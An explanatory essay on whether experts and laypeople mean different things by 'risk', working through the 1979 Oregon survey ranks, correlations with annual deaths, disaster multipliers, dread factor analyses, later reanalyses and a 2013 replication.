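# Whether experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk" in comparative surveys

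## The original comparison of expert and lay risk ratings

Comparative surveys are a standard tool in research on risk perception. Researchers ask professional risk assessors and laypeople to rate how risky the same activities and technologies are, such as driving, surgery or nuclear power. The two groups often give different ratings. This matters to governments and companies because they have to decide whether to correct public worry about a technology or act on it.

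Experts and laypeople may rate risks differently because experts know more, or because the two groups mean different things by "risk". Much of the case for the second explanation goes back to one survey from Oregon. In *Rating the risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared the ratings of 15 experts with those of three lay groups. They concluded that the experts equated risk with the number of people a hazard kills in a year, while the lay groups seemed to have something more in mind. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1981) discussed the comparison again in *Perceived risk*, written for a Royal Society volume, alongside the biases that affect both lay and expert judgement. They also drew lessons for informing people about risk and for forecasting how the public would respond to nuclear power.

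### The quantities involved

A risk rating is the number or rank that a respondent gives when asked how risky something is. It has no natural unit, so a reader has to work out what the respondent meant by it. A hypothetical example helps distinguish several possible meanings. Suppose that small accidents at a chemical plant kill 10 workers every year, and that the plant also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a gas release that would kill 50,000 people in the next town.

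Recorded annual deaths are the deaths statisticians count for a given year, so an event that has never happened adds none. For the plant, the figure is 10 in nearly every year.

Expected annual deaths are the sum, over all possible events in a year, of each event's probability times the number of people it would kill. The gas release adds 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5, which brings the plant's expected annual deaths to 15.

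Catastrophic potential is a hazard's capacity to kill many people in one event. For the plant, that is the 50,000 deaths a release could cause, however unlikely a release is. A sport that kills 15 people a year, one at a time, has the same expected annual deaths as the plant but almost no catastrophic potential.

"Dread" can mean a rated feeling of fear about a hazard. It also became the usual name for a composite score that combines ratings of that feeling with ratings of how catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable a hazard's effects are. Researchers produce such scores with factor analysis, which groups characteristics whose ratings rise and fall together across many hazards.

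People can accept the arithmetic without calling the plant and the sport equally risky. In *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies that the US National Research Council printed with a 1989 report, Fischhoff described the conversion used above, in which an analyst multiplies a possible loss by its annual probability and adds the result to the routine toll. He considered it a question of values whether to make this conversion, which gives large losses of life no special weight. It is also a question of values whether to weight all routine deaths equally or give more weight to the deaths of young people, or of people who get no benefit from the technology.

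### The design of the survey

The lay respondents who rated risk were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), 30 college students, and 25 members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people. The experts were 15 people who worked on risk assessment. Critics later objected to the makeup of this small panel.

All four groups rated the same 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns, motor vehicles, food colouring, skiing and home appliances. They were asked to rate the present "risk of death" from each to US society as a whole, rather than to themselves. The question therefore left out injury, illness and environmental damage. The instructions also specified which deaths to count under each item. Motor vehicle deaths, for instance, were to include those from collisions with bicycles and pedestrians.

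Respondents then ordered the 30 items from least to most risky, gave the least risky item a 10, and rated the others relative to it. According to the instructions reported in *Rating the Risks*, a 12 meant that an item was 1.2 times as risky as the least risky one, and a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers urged respondents to cross-check their numbers and adjust them until they believed the numbers were right.

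Each respondent set their own reference point on this scale by choosing which item got the 10. If one person gives the 10 to vaccinations and another gives it to power mowers, a rating of 200 from each may not express the same amount of risk. The scale also has no fixed unit. The instructions specified death as the outcome, but not whether respondents should think of deaths in an ordinary year, averaged over a long period, or in the worst year they could imagine. Differences in reference point affect rankings less than raw ratings, and the survey's best-known result is a table of ranks.

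### The ranks

The table below lists 16 of the 30 items, with rank 1 as the most risky. The last column gives the squared difference between the League's and the experts' ranks, for the calculation further down.

| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts | Squared difference, League and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 361 |
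| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 | 81 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| Spray cans | 14 | 13 | 23 | 26 | 144 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 | 196 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 | 81 |
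| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 | 81 |
| Contraceptives | 20 | 9 | 22 | 11 | 81 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 | 225 |
| Food preservatives | 25 | 12 | 28 | 14 | 121 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 | 25 |

The best-known disagreement is over nuclear power, which League members and students ranked first, the Active Club eighth, and the experts twentieth. The experts also ranked police work and mountain climbing well below where the lay groups did, but they ranked X-rays, surgery, swimming and ordinary electric power higher. X-rays, for example, were 7th for the experts and 22nd for the League. Greater anxiety among the public could therefore explain only the hazards that the lay groups ranked higher than the experts did.

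Spearman's rank correlation, usually written ρ (rho), turns the overall agreement between two orderings into a single number. It equals 1 when the orderings match exactly, 0 when they have no relation, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n items and no ties, and with d for the difference between an item's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the League and the experts, the squared differences over all 30 items add up to 1,828. The 16 rows shown supply 1,429 of that, and the 14 rows left out supply the other 399. The denominator is 30 × 899 = 26,970, so

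$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 1{,}828}{26{,}970} \approx 0.59$$

The League's and the experts' rankings agreed moderately. For two unrelated rankings of 30 items, the squared rank differences would sum to about 4,495 on average, so these two were a good deal closer than expected by chance. Both groups ranked motor vehicles, handguns and smoking in their top four and vaccinations near the bottom.

Nuclear power accounts for 361 of the 1,828 total in squared rank differences, about a fifth and more than any other item. Dropping it and re-ranking the remaining 29 items raises ρ only to about 0.66. An explanation that applies only to nuclear power therefore leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

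The lay groups also disagreed among themselves, which the phrase "experts versus the public" tends to hide. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.92 for the League and the Active Club, but only 0.67 for the students and the Active Club, close to the 0.64 for the students and the experts. Students rated contraceptives and food preservatives much riskier than the other lay groups did, and ranked swimming the least risky of the 30 items. The Active Club rated pesticides and spray cans much less risky than the other lay groups did.

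### Ratings compared with annual deaths

The ranks show that the groups differed, but not what each group was rating. To investigate this, the researchers collected the best technical estimates they could find of how many people each item killed per year in the United States. They found estimates for 25 of the 30 items and correlated them with each group's average ratings. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club, and 0.50 for students.

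Each of these figures is based on a group's average ratings of 25 hazards, so individual experts' ratings may not have tracked deaths that closely. A correlation over 25 points also has statistical limits, especially when a few hazards kill far more people than the rest. Still, the contrast is large. You could predict the experts' average ratings fairly well from the death estimates alone, but the lay groups' average ratings only roughly.

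The benchmark combined recorded annual deaths for some hazards with calculated deaths for others. Commercial aviation and handguns had good statistics from counts of known victims. For nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants, the available figures rested on what *Rating the Risks* called "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes." The researchers found no estimate for food colouring. Later discussions sometimes treat the benchmark as "expected annual deaths", but Fischhoff was more careful when he later wrote that expert ratings approximate the number of "recorded or estimated fatalities in a typical year."

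The mixture matters little for most of the list. Motorcycles and swimming kill people one or a few at a time, every year, so recorded deaths and expected deaths are close. The two can differ when a hazard's worst event is rare and huge, as with the invented chemical plant, where recorded deaths are 10 and expected deaths are 15. Nuclear power was the main item of that kind on the list. A correlation of 0.92 across 25 mostly ordinary hazards therefore cannot establish whether the experts had recorded or expected deaths in mind. The distinction matters most for hazards with rare, huge accidents, which are the kind people argue about.

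The calculated entries may also be partly circular. Risk assessors produce such calculations and read each other's work, so an expert whose rating agreed with a calculated estimate may have known the literature behind it. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for nuclear power than for handguns, though this would not make the estimate wrong.

### What the authors inferred

Slovic and colleagues concluded from the 0.92 correlation that the experts viewed a technology's risk as synonymous with its annual fatalities. They suggested more tentatively, based on the lay groups' moderate correlations, that risk might also mean something besides fatalities to lay respondents.

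The correlation between experts' ratings and annual deaths does not prove that experts mean only annual deaths by "risk". An expert could define risk as a worried League member does, as ordinary deaths plus a heavy extra weight for possible disasters, but believe that disasters are extremely improbable or would be fairly small. The extra weight would then add almost nothing, and this expert's ratings would follow annual deaths as closely as those of a colleague who never thinks about disasters. The choice of hazards makes the two experts hard to tell apart, since disaster played only a small part in most of the 30 items.

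Another result from the same research does favour the authors' reading. All four groups rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether its effects were delayed, and whether it was catastrophic or dreaded. The groups' average answers were quite similar, with nuclear power at or near the undesirable end of every scale. Yet the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, while the lay ratings rose with dread and with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. The experts recognised that certain hazards were dreadful and catastrophic but did not let that affect their risk ratings.

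This is probably the best evidence in the 1979 article that the groups were using "risk" differently, but it is incomplete. People can agree that a hazard is the catastrophic kind and still disagree sharply about how many people the catastrophe would kill or how likely it is.

### Difference of meaning and difference of belief

Two groups mean different things by "risk" when they hold the same beliefs about a hazard but combine them into a risk rating differently. If they give different estimates of the same quantity, such as a probability or a death toll, they differ in their beliefs.

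Two colleagues, Ann and Ben, drive to the same airport. The motorway takes 40 minutes on 19 days out of 20, and three hours on the other day, when there is a jam. The back roads always take 55 minutes. Asked which route is worse, Ann says the back roads, because the motorway averages 47 minutes. Ben says the motorway, because it is the only route that could make him miss a flight. They already agree about the journey times and probabilities, so showing Ben traffic statistics would not change his answer. They disagree because Ann uses "worse" to mean slower on average, while Ben uses it to mean slower on a bad day.

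Suppose instead that Ben cares only about the average, as Ann does, but thinks the jam happens one day in four. On his figures the motorway averages 75 minutes, so he again calls it the worse route, but this time traffic statistics could settle their disagreement. A survey that recorded only the answer "motorway" would not show whether Ben differed from Ann in what he cares about or in how often he expects the jam.

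A risk rating depends on what people believe about a hazard and how much weight they give to its different aspects. The League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first and the experts ranked it twentieth, a gap that could come from different beliefs, different weights, or both. What a government should do about the gap depends on which explanation is right. Fischhoff argued that a group can define words however it wants, provided that it uses them consistently and doesn't obscure important differences of substance. Better data on reactor accidents will not settle which definition of risk to use for policy, which he argued is a political question about what a society should be concerned with.

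Evidence can correct mistaken beliefs about fact, but laypeople are not always the ones who are mistaken. Fischhoff distinguished two kinds of case. When the public has no source except the experts, a gap between them usually means that the message was lost or garbled. In other cases, the public knows something the experts don't. One of his examples was a Canadian inquiry into a proposed pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, where people native to the far North knew of dangers from moving pack ice and scouring of the sea bed that the pipeline's planners had missed. He added that investigations after accidents often find that the people operating a machine knew of faults its designers had overlooked.

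He would also conclude that people disagreed about facts only after ruling out disagreement about terminology, which problem is under discussion, the fairness of the decision process, and what anyone can feasibly do. Considering feasibility helps avoid a common misreading of surveys. A person may accept that cars will kill far more people than reactors over the next century and still campaign only against reactors, because that is where campaigning might succeed. It is therefore hard to infer how large people think a risk is from their activism, or what they want done about it from their risk ratings.

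Later accounts from the Oregon researchers suggest that experts and laypeople differed over nuclear power both in what they meant by "risk" and in what they believed about the technology. Fischhoff wrote that laypeople asked for deaths in an average year gave numbers fairly similar to the experts', but that their risk ratings combined those numbers with other features such as catastrophic potential. This is a difference in meaning. He added that lay and expert judgements of catastrophic potential matched for some technologies and diverged for others, with nuclear power as his example of divergence, so the two groups also differed in belief. A first-person account in Scientific American describes both differences. Experts and laypeople agreed that nuclear power's toll in a typical year was low, but the public emphasised what could happen in a very bad year, and the experts saw less potential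 for trouble. The article describes the two sides as "talking past each other", which fits the difference in emphasis better than the disagreement about how bad things could get.

A single rating per hazard cannot show how much each factor contributed to the gap between rank 1 and rank 20. Measuring that requires separate questions about an ordinary year and a disastrous one, and the Oregon researchers asked their League and student respondents both.

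## Checking what lay ratings measure

### Estimated deaths in an average year

Laypeople might rate hazards by annual deaths, as the experts did, but have the numbers wrong. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. In one experiment, the researchers told students and League of Women Voters members that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the toll from 40 other causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that respondents usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest people. But respondents thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also judged homicides to be about as frequent as stroke deaths, which were about 11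 times as common.

If lay risk ratings were death counts with errors like these, they would match laypeople's own estimates of deaths much better than the technical estimates. The Oregon researchers checked this by asking League members and students how many people each of the 30 activities and technologies would kill in an average year. According to *Rating the Risks*, the lay risk ratings followed these estimates no more closely than they followed the technical estimates, with which they had correlated at only 0.62 and 0.50. Nuclear power, for example, had the highest risk rating but the lowest estimate of deaths.

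Lay death estimates are rough, and random error in them would weaken any correlation with the ratings. Small changes to a question can also change the estimates greatly. Most estimates fell, some by as much as a factor of five, when the researchers used the 1,000 annual deaths from electrocution as the reference point instead of the 50,000 from motor vehicles. Slovic and colleagues also described an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor on influenza. People who estimated its death rate directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others, told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year, estimated an average of 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000 cases.

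A low reference point mostly lowers the estimates together, though, so it should change their order much less than their size. Rough estimation therefore probably doesn't explain why nuclear power, the hazard with the fewest estimated deaths, got the highest risk rating. For nuclear power at least, League members and students weren't rating deaths in an average year, even though the survey asked them about the "risk of death".

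### Estimated deaths in a disastrous year

An estimate of deaths in an average year leaves out the accident that people worry about most. The researchers therefore asked respondents to estimate a disaster multiplier, the ratio of deaths in a disastrous year to deaths in an average one. Someone who expects 20 deaths from nuclear power in an average year and gives a multiplier of 500 expects 10,000 in a disastrous year.

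Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected 100,000 or more. *Rating the Risks* compares these figures with the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and with the most people nearby, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about 2,000,000 to 1, assuming 100 working reactors. At those odds, such an accident adds less than 0.002 to expected annual deaths.

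The comparison is inexact because prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which respondents may have included. A review committee also concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error, but could not determine by how much. Still, a quarter of the lay respondents expected at least 30 times the official worst case, which is a large difference of belief.

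It may not be the whole difference. The disaster multiplier measures how bad a disastrous year would be, but the researchers did not ask how likely such a year was. Suppose a League member defines risk as expected annual deaths and thinks a nuclear disaster would kill 100,000 people. To rank nuclear power level with motor vehicles, at 50,000 deaths a year, she would have to expect a disaster every two years. If she thinks a disaster would kill 10,000, she would have to expect five a year. More than 60% of respondents put the toll at 10,000 or less.

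The most worried people may have held beliefs extreme enough to explain their ratings. Slovic and colleagues wrote that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. One accident in 50 years that kills a million people averages 20,000 deaths a year, fewer than motor vehicles cause but far more than most items on the list. If it killed 2.5 million, the average would be 50,000 a year, about the same as for motor vehicles. An opponent with these beliefs could rank nuclear power first while meaning the same thing by "risk" as the experts did. Respondents who expected fewer deaths but also ranked it first must have given disasters extra weight or counted something besides deaths. We can't tell from group averages how many respondents of each kind there were.

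The Oregon researchers thought that the potential for disaster explained "much or all" of nuclear power's high rating relative to its annual deaths. They called it only a partial explanation of the survey as a whole, because most of the 30 hazards have little potential for disaster. Power mowers, for example, would kill about as many people in a disastrous year as in any other. Fear of a single huge accident also doesn't explain why the lay groups ranked police work so much higher than the experts did.

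### Dread and severity

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a chapter from the early 1980s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported the correlations between risk ratings and the nine characteristics for the 95 lay respondents combined. Across the 30 hazards, average risk ratings correlated 0.71 with severity (the chance that a mishap would be fatal), 0.68 with dread and 0.30 with catastrophic potential. The near-zero correlation with voluntariness (−0.05) is surprising because an influential 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr had concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefits. People may find a voluntary risk more acceptable without thinking it is smaller.

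The researchers then predicted the League's and students' risk ratings from four quantities: estimated deaths in an average year, disaster multipliers, dread and severity. The multiple correlation, which is the correlation between the actual ratings and the best weighted sum of the predictors, was 0.95. Together, the four quantities therefore accounted for about 90% of the variation in average ratings (0.95 squared).

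This is an impressive fit, but it is weaker evidence of what laypeople mean by "risk" than it appears. Of the nine characteristics, dread and severity had the highest correlations with lay risk ratings, and choosing the best predictors from a longer list tends to exaggerate the fit. Two of the four quantities are estimates of deaths, and a third, severity, is a belief about how often mishaps kill. Only dread is plainly a feeling, and people may dread a hazard because they expect it to kill.

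### How factor analysis produces "dread" and "unknown"

Many of the nine characteristics overlap. For example, people tend to rate a voluntary risk as controllable and well known too, so it is hard to tell which of the three matters. Factor analysis merges them instead of separating their effects.

The calculation starts with each hazard's average rating on each characteristic and the correlation between every pair of characteristics across hazards. The Oregon group used a version called principal components analysis, in which the first factor is the weighted sum of the characteristics that captures as much of their variation as possible. The second factor captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the first. A characteristic's loading is its correlation with a factor. A loading near 1 means that the two rise and fall almost together, and a loading near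 −1 means that one almost always falls as the other rises.

The table gives the loadings from two studies of the same 30 hazards. The Oregon group ran the earlier one with League members and their spouses and published it in 1978 as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Fox-Glassman and Weber replicated it in 2013, and *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) reports both sets of figures.

| High end of the scale | 1978, factor 1 ("unknown") | 1978, factor 2 ("dread") | 2013, factor 1 ("unknown") | 2013, factor 2 ("dread") |
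|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed effects | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
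| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The squared loadings in a column, added up and divided by the number of characteristics, give the share of all the variation that the factor accounts for. For the dread factor in 2013,

$$\frac{0.65^2 + (-0.18)^2 + 0.03^2 + \dots + 0.67^2}{9} \approx \frac{3.31}{9} \approx 0.37$$

The unknown factor accounted for another 47%, so two numbers per hazard preserved 84% of the information in nine.

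Researchers choose the factors' names after looking at the loadings, and the names can mislead. In 1978, ratings of dread loaded slightly more heavily on the "unknown" factor (0.67) than on the one later called "dread" (0.60), which mostly reflected whether a mishap would kill. By 2013, the dread factor also included lack of control and involuntary exposure. Fox-Glassman and Weber warned that neither sample was large enough for a quantitative comparison, so part of this shift may be due to chance. The analyst's choices also affect the loadings. Those above are unrotated, whereas the 1979 analysis rotated the factors, a standard step that redistributes the variation between them to make them easier to interpret.

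None of the nine scales covered irreversibility, meaning whether a harm can be undone. The closest item appeared in a larger study, for which the Oregon group asked 175 people in 1978 and 1979 to rate 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. One characteristic was how far pursuing an activity now poses risks to future generations. This is related to irreversibility but differs from it, since a worker who loses a hand suffers an irreversible harm that threatens no future generation, and a waste site whose leak threatens several generations may still be possible to clean up.

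Slovic and colleagues mapped hazards using 18 characteristics. Their dread factor combined threat to future generations with catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, lack of control, involuntary exposure and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high dread score whether people fear lasting harm, many deaths at once or being unable to protect themselves.

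### A reanalysis of the 90-hazard study

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalyzed the 90-hazard data to try to separate these characteristics. They dropped six items, including terrorism and warfare, which they considered inherently dangerous and outside the normal concerns of a risk manager. For the remaining 84, they predicted the average risk and dread ratings using regression, which estimates how much each predictor matters when the others stay fixed.

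Three of the nine original predictors (voluntariness, newness and equity) had no significant effect. The table shows the model with the other six. The coefficients are standardised to put predictors measured in different units on a common scale. The t-statistics in brackets show how clearly each coefficient differs from zero, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

| Predictor | Effect on dread rating | Effect on risk rating |
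|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | 0.57 (5.02) | 0.77 (7.91) |
| Estimated deaths in an average year | 0.05 (0.59) | 0.37 (4.85) |
| Immediacy of effects | 0.37 (3.62) | 0.28 (3.20) |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.21 (2.39) | −0.10 (1.32) |
| Personal pleasure | −0.38 (4.98) | −0.19 (2.92) |
| Economic benefit | −0.28 (3.44) | −0.14 (1.97) |

The model accounted for 81% of the variation in risk ratings and 74% in dread. Threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of both. Estimated deaths were the second-strongest predictor of risk ratings but had almost no effect on dread. The researchers therefore rejected the common assumption that the two ratings measure the same thing.

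Catastrophic potential had no clear effect on risk ratings once the other predictors were in the model, but people may still have considered it. Hazards that seem to threaten future generations also tend to seem catastrophic, and when two predictors overlap like this, a regression can attribute the effects of both to one of them. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's separate estimates, catastrophic potential had a significant effect on the ratings of technologies but not on those of consumer products and activities. They suggested that the difference might simply be because products and activities hardly vary in how catastrophic they are.

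The ranking of predictors also depends on the scale. To check their results, Gregory and Mendelsohn reduced every rating to low, middle or high, and grouped the death estimates into 10 or fewer, 11 to 99, and 100 or more. Estimated deaths then became the strongest predictor of risk ratings by a wide margin, at 0.62, and threat to future generations fell to 0.30. Deaths also had a significant effect on dread, at 0.23. Gregory and Mendelsohn described their results as robust to the change. Their broad finding that ratings reflect more than deaths is robust, but their claim that concern for future generations outweighs deaths is not, nor is their conclusion that expected deaths do not explain dread at all.

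Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought pleasure or economic gain. They inferred that a risk rating is partly a net judgement, in which people have already subtracted some of the benefit. If so, two groups could agree about every harm a technology might cause and still give it different risk ratings, because one group enjoys or profits from it. Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication did not support this. Its respondents rated either risks or benefits, with instructions to ignore the other, and the two sets of averages were not significantly related. Benefits may affect risk ratings mainly when the same person judges both, or when a survey separates pleasure from economic gain, as the 1978–79 one did.

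### The 2013 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the original 30 hazards, the nine characteristics and most of the wording. They recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 75 after removing people who had not read the instructions. Only 33 of them rated risk, and the other 42 rated benefits.

The order of the risk ratings had hardly changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Handguns now came first and nuclear power second. Nuclear power still had the highest dread rating of the 30 hazards, but respondents thought its risks much better known than League members had in 1978.

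The separate effects of the nine characteristics were far less stable. Dread and severity still correlated strongly with risk ratings when taken one at a time, but neither had a significant effect in a regression on all nine. Four other characteristics did. A one-point move on a seven-point scale went with a higher risk rating by

- 17.3 points if those exposed knew the risk better,
- 14.7 points if the risk was more controllable,
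- 14.4 points if it was newer,
- 10.2 points if it was less voluntary.

These effects are large, given that average ratings ranged only from 17 to 77. They are also odd, because it is hard to see why being able to control a risk would make it seem greater. A regression with nine overlapping predictors and 30 hazards can easily produce coefficients like these, and a slightly different set of hazards might have reversed some of them. Fox-Glassman and Weber got a simpler result when they replaced the nine characteristics with the two factors, which accounted for 60% of the variation. Risk ratings rose with the dread factor and fell with the unknown factor, so people rated risks higher when they thought those risks were better understood. This conflicts with the popular idea that the public mainly fears the unfamiliar.

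In the original data, Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a hazard's risk rating and how much people wanted its risk reduced. The equivalent correlations in 2013 were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was significant. But some of the averages behind that result are hard to believe. If taken literally, they mean respondents thought skiing needed to be 7 to 12 times safer, while the present risk of smoking was about right. So it would be unwise to conclude that risk ratings are now unrelated to what people want done.

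The replication also left out estimated deaths and disaster multipliers. It confirms that the pattern of lay ratings has lasted, but it can't show whether people still rate nuclear power as high-risk while expecting few deaths from it in an ordinary year.

### Whether dread is part of the judgement

All of these analyses are correlational, and a correlation between dread and risk ratings could have at least three explanations. People may count dread when they judge how risky something is, and only this explanation makes dread part of what laypeople mean by "risk". They may instead judge something risky first and dread it as a result. Or a belief, for example that a reactor accident would kill 100,000 people, may raise both ratings.

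Gregory and Mendelsohn's results offer some evidence against the second possibility, that dread simply follows from judging something risky. If it did, anything that raised the risk rating should also raise dread, but higher estimated deaths raised the risk rating and left dread almost unchanged. That contrast shrank when they changed the scale, so it is weak evidence.

Several of the Oregon group's own observations favour the third explanation. The group traced nuclear power's high rating largely to the number of deaths people expected in a disaster. *Facts vs. Fears* also pointed out that people don't dread diagnostic X-rays and often underestimate their danger, although X-rays carry similar risks of cancer and genetic damage. A fear of radiation itself would apply to both technologies. The group suggested that people saw nuclear power as uncontrollable, lethal and potentially catastrophic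 because they associated it with nuclear weapons. On that account, dread comes with beliefs about what could happen, which could be right or wrong.

Even the unknown factor may partly reflect beliefs about future accidents. Slovic and colleagues described a study in which 78 students rated 30 hazardous activities and technologies on how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. These ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the two combined. A small accident in a poorly understood technology is a reason to think a large one more likely. Someone who draws that conclusion has changed a belief about probability and can still mean the same thing by "risk".

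Comparing individuals is another way to test whether laypeople count dread when they rate risk. A high correlation between dread and risk across hazards can arise just because almost everyone agrees that nuclear power is both more dreadful and riskier than bicycles. But if each person counted dread when rating risk, the people who dreaded nuclear power most should also have rated it riskiest. Slovic and colleagues checked this by correlating the 95 laypeople's ratings of dread and risk within each hazard.

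| Characteristic | Correlation with risk rating across 30 hazards | Average correlation across people, within a hazard | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desire for risk reduction | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The correlations with dread and severity fell by roughly two thirds. The researchers had expected low figures, since careless answers average out in a group but not in one person's ratings, and people use rating scales differently. Correlations are also low when people nearly agree, as they do about how catastrophic bicycles are. These problems can't fully explain the drop, because the same people's risk ratings still correlated 0.43 on average with their desire for risk reduction. Dread ratings seem to predict which hazards people consider risky much better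 than they predict which people consider a given hazard risky.

Slovic and colleagues cited a 1982 study of nuclear power by Gardner and others that found stronger results in a more varied sample. Its 367 respondents included environmentalists, car wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships found when comparing hazards also appeared when comparing these people. That supports a link between the characteristics and risk ratings in individuals, but it doesn't show which causes which.

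Slovic and colleagues proposed an experiment that could show more. Researchers would invent hazards on paper and vary their characteristics independently, so that catastrophic potential, scientific uncertainty and dread no longer overlapped. Each person would rate the whole set, and the ratings would show how much weight that person gave to each characteristic. Researchers would also specify the facts about each hazard, which would remove most differences in what respondents believed about it. Slovic and colleagues noted that some of the combinations might not exist in reality and could be hard to judge. Dread is especially hard to vary, because researchers can state how many people a hazard would kill but can't make respondents dread it just by describing it as dreadful.

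Researchers can also ask what people bring up without prompting. In the rating studies, respondents must rate every hazard on a supplied list of characteristics, including any they would not have thought of themselves. When Earle and Lindell used open-ended questions about hazardous industrial facilities, many of their results matched those of the rating studies, but respondents showed no spontaneous concern for future generations. Yet threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of risk ratings in Gregory and Mendelsohn's main analysis. People may care about future generations only when asked, or the item may have measured something they already had in mind, such as the size of a possible disaster.

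## Checking what quantity the question asked for

In the 1979 survey, League of Women Voters members ranked police work 8th for risk and the experts ranked it 17th. Fear of a huge accident can't explain this gap, since police officers rarely die in large numbers at once. The two groups may instead have counted deaths differently. Far fewer officers die on duty each year than people die from cars or smoking, but one officer's chance of dying on duty may still be high.

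### Total deaths and each participant's chance of death

A death rate depends on its denominator, which could be the whole population, the number of participants or the hours of exposure. Suppose that 100,000 Americans climb mountains and 40 of them die climbing each year. The Oregon researchers used a figure of 50,000 car deaths a year, which is 1,250 times as many. But each climber would have a 40 in 100,000 chance of dying on a mountain in a given year, while the average American, in a country that then had about 205 million people, had about a 24 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road. On these figures, climbing causes very few of the country's deaths but is a serious risk for climbers.

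Changing the denominator can reverse a trend. In his 1989 guide, Fischhoff cited an example from Crouch and Wilson about coal mines. Over 30 years, accidental deaths per ton of coal had fallen sharply, but deaths per employee had risen slightly. The two trends differed because each miner now produced more coal. Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton suited a government that needs a certain amount of coal, while deaths per employee might matter more to a labour leader.

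Counting deaths by time or distance changes the order again. Slovic and colleagues reprinted Richard Wilson's list of activities that each add one in a million to a person's chance of death. The list included six minutes in a canoe and 300 miles in a car. Far fewer people die in canoes than in cars because few people spend much time in canoes.

In *Cognitive Components of Risk Ratings*, von Winterfeldt, John and Borcherding (1981) investigated which quantity laypeople have in mind when they rate risk. They asked German and American students to rate the "overall risk" of 14 activities that can cause accidental deaths, such as hang gliding and living near a nuclear reactor. The students also estimated deaths in an average year, an individual's yearly chance of death, and deaths in a disastrous accident.

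The risk ratings correlated most closely with the individual's chance of death and not at all with average annual deaths. Estimates of deaths in a disaster mattered for activities that were unlikely to kill any one person but could kill many at once. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the results, because the students' estimates were reasonably accurate. Their attitudes to nuclear energy affected the estimates only moderately.

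The Oregon researchers asked their lay respondents about deaths in average and disastrous years, but not about an individual's chance of death, so the survey could not directly show whether League members were rating that chance. The studies also differed in wording, which may have mattered. "Living near a nuclear reactor" describes one person's situation, whereas "nuclear power" describes an industry. Von Winterfeldt's students rated "overall risk", while the Oregon researchers asked about the risk of death to US society as a whole.

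Still, a difference in denominator could explain some of the disagreement in the 1979 ranks. If League members leaned towards each participant's chance of death and the experts towards the national total, League members should have ranked activities with few participants higher than the experts did. Besides police work, they ranked hunting (13th, against the experts' 23rd), mountain climbing (15th against 29th) and skiing (21st against 30th) much higher. These four activities account for 458 of the 1,828 total in squared rank differences, about a quarter and more than nuclear power's 361.

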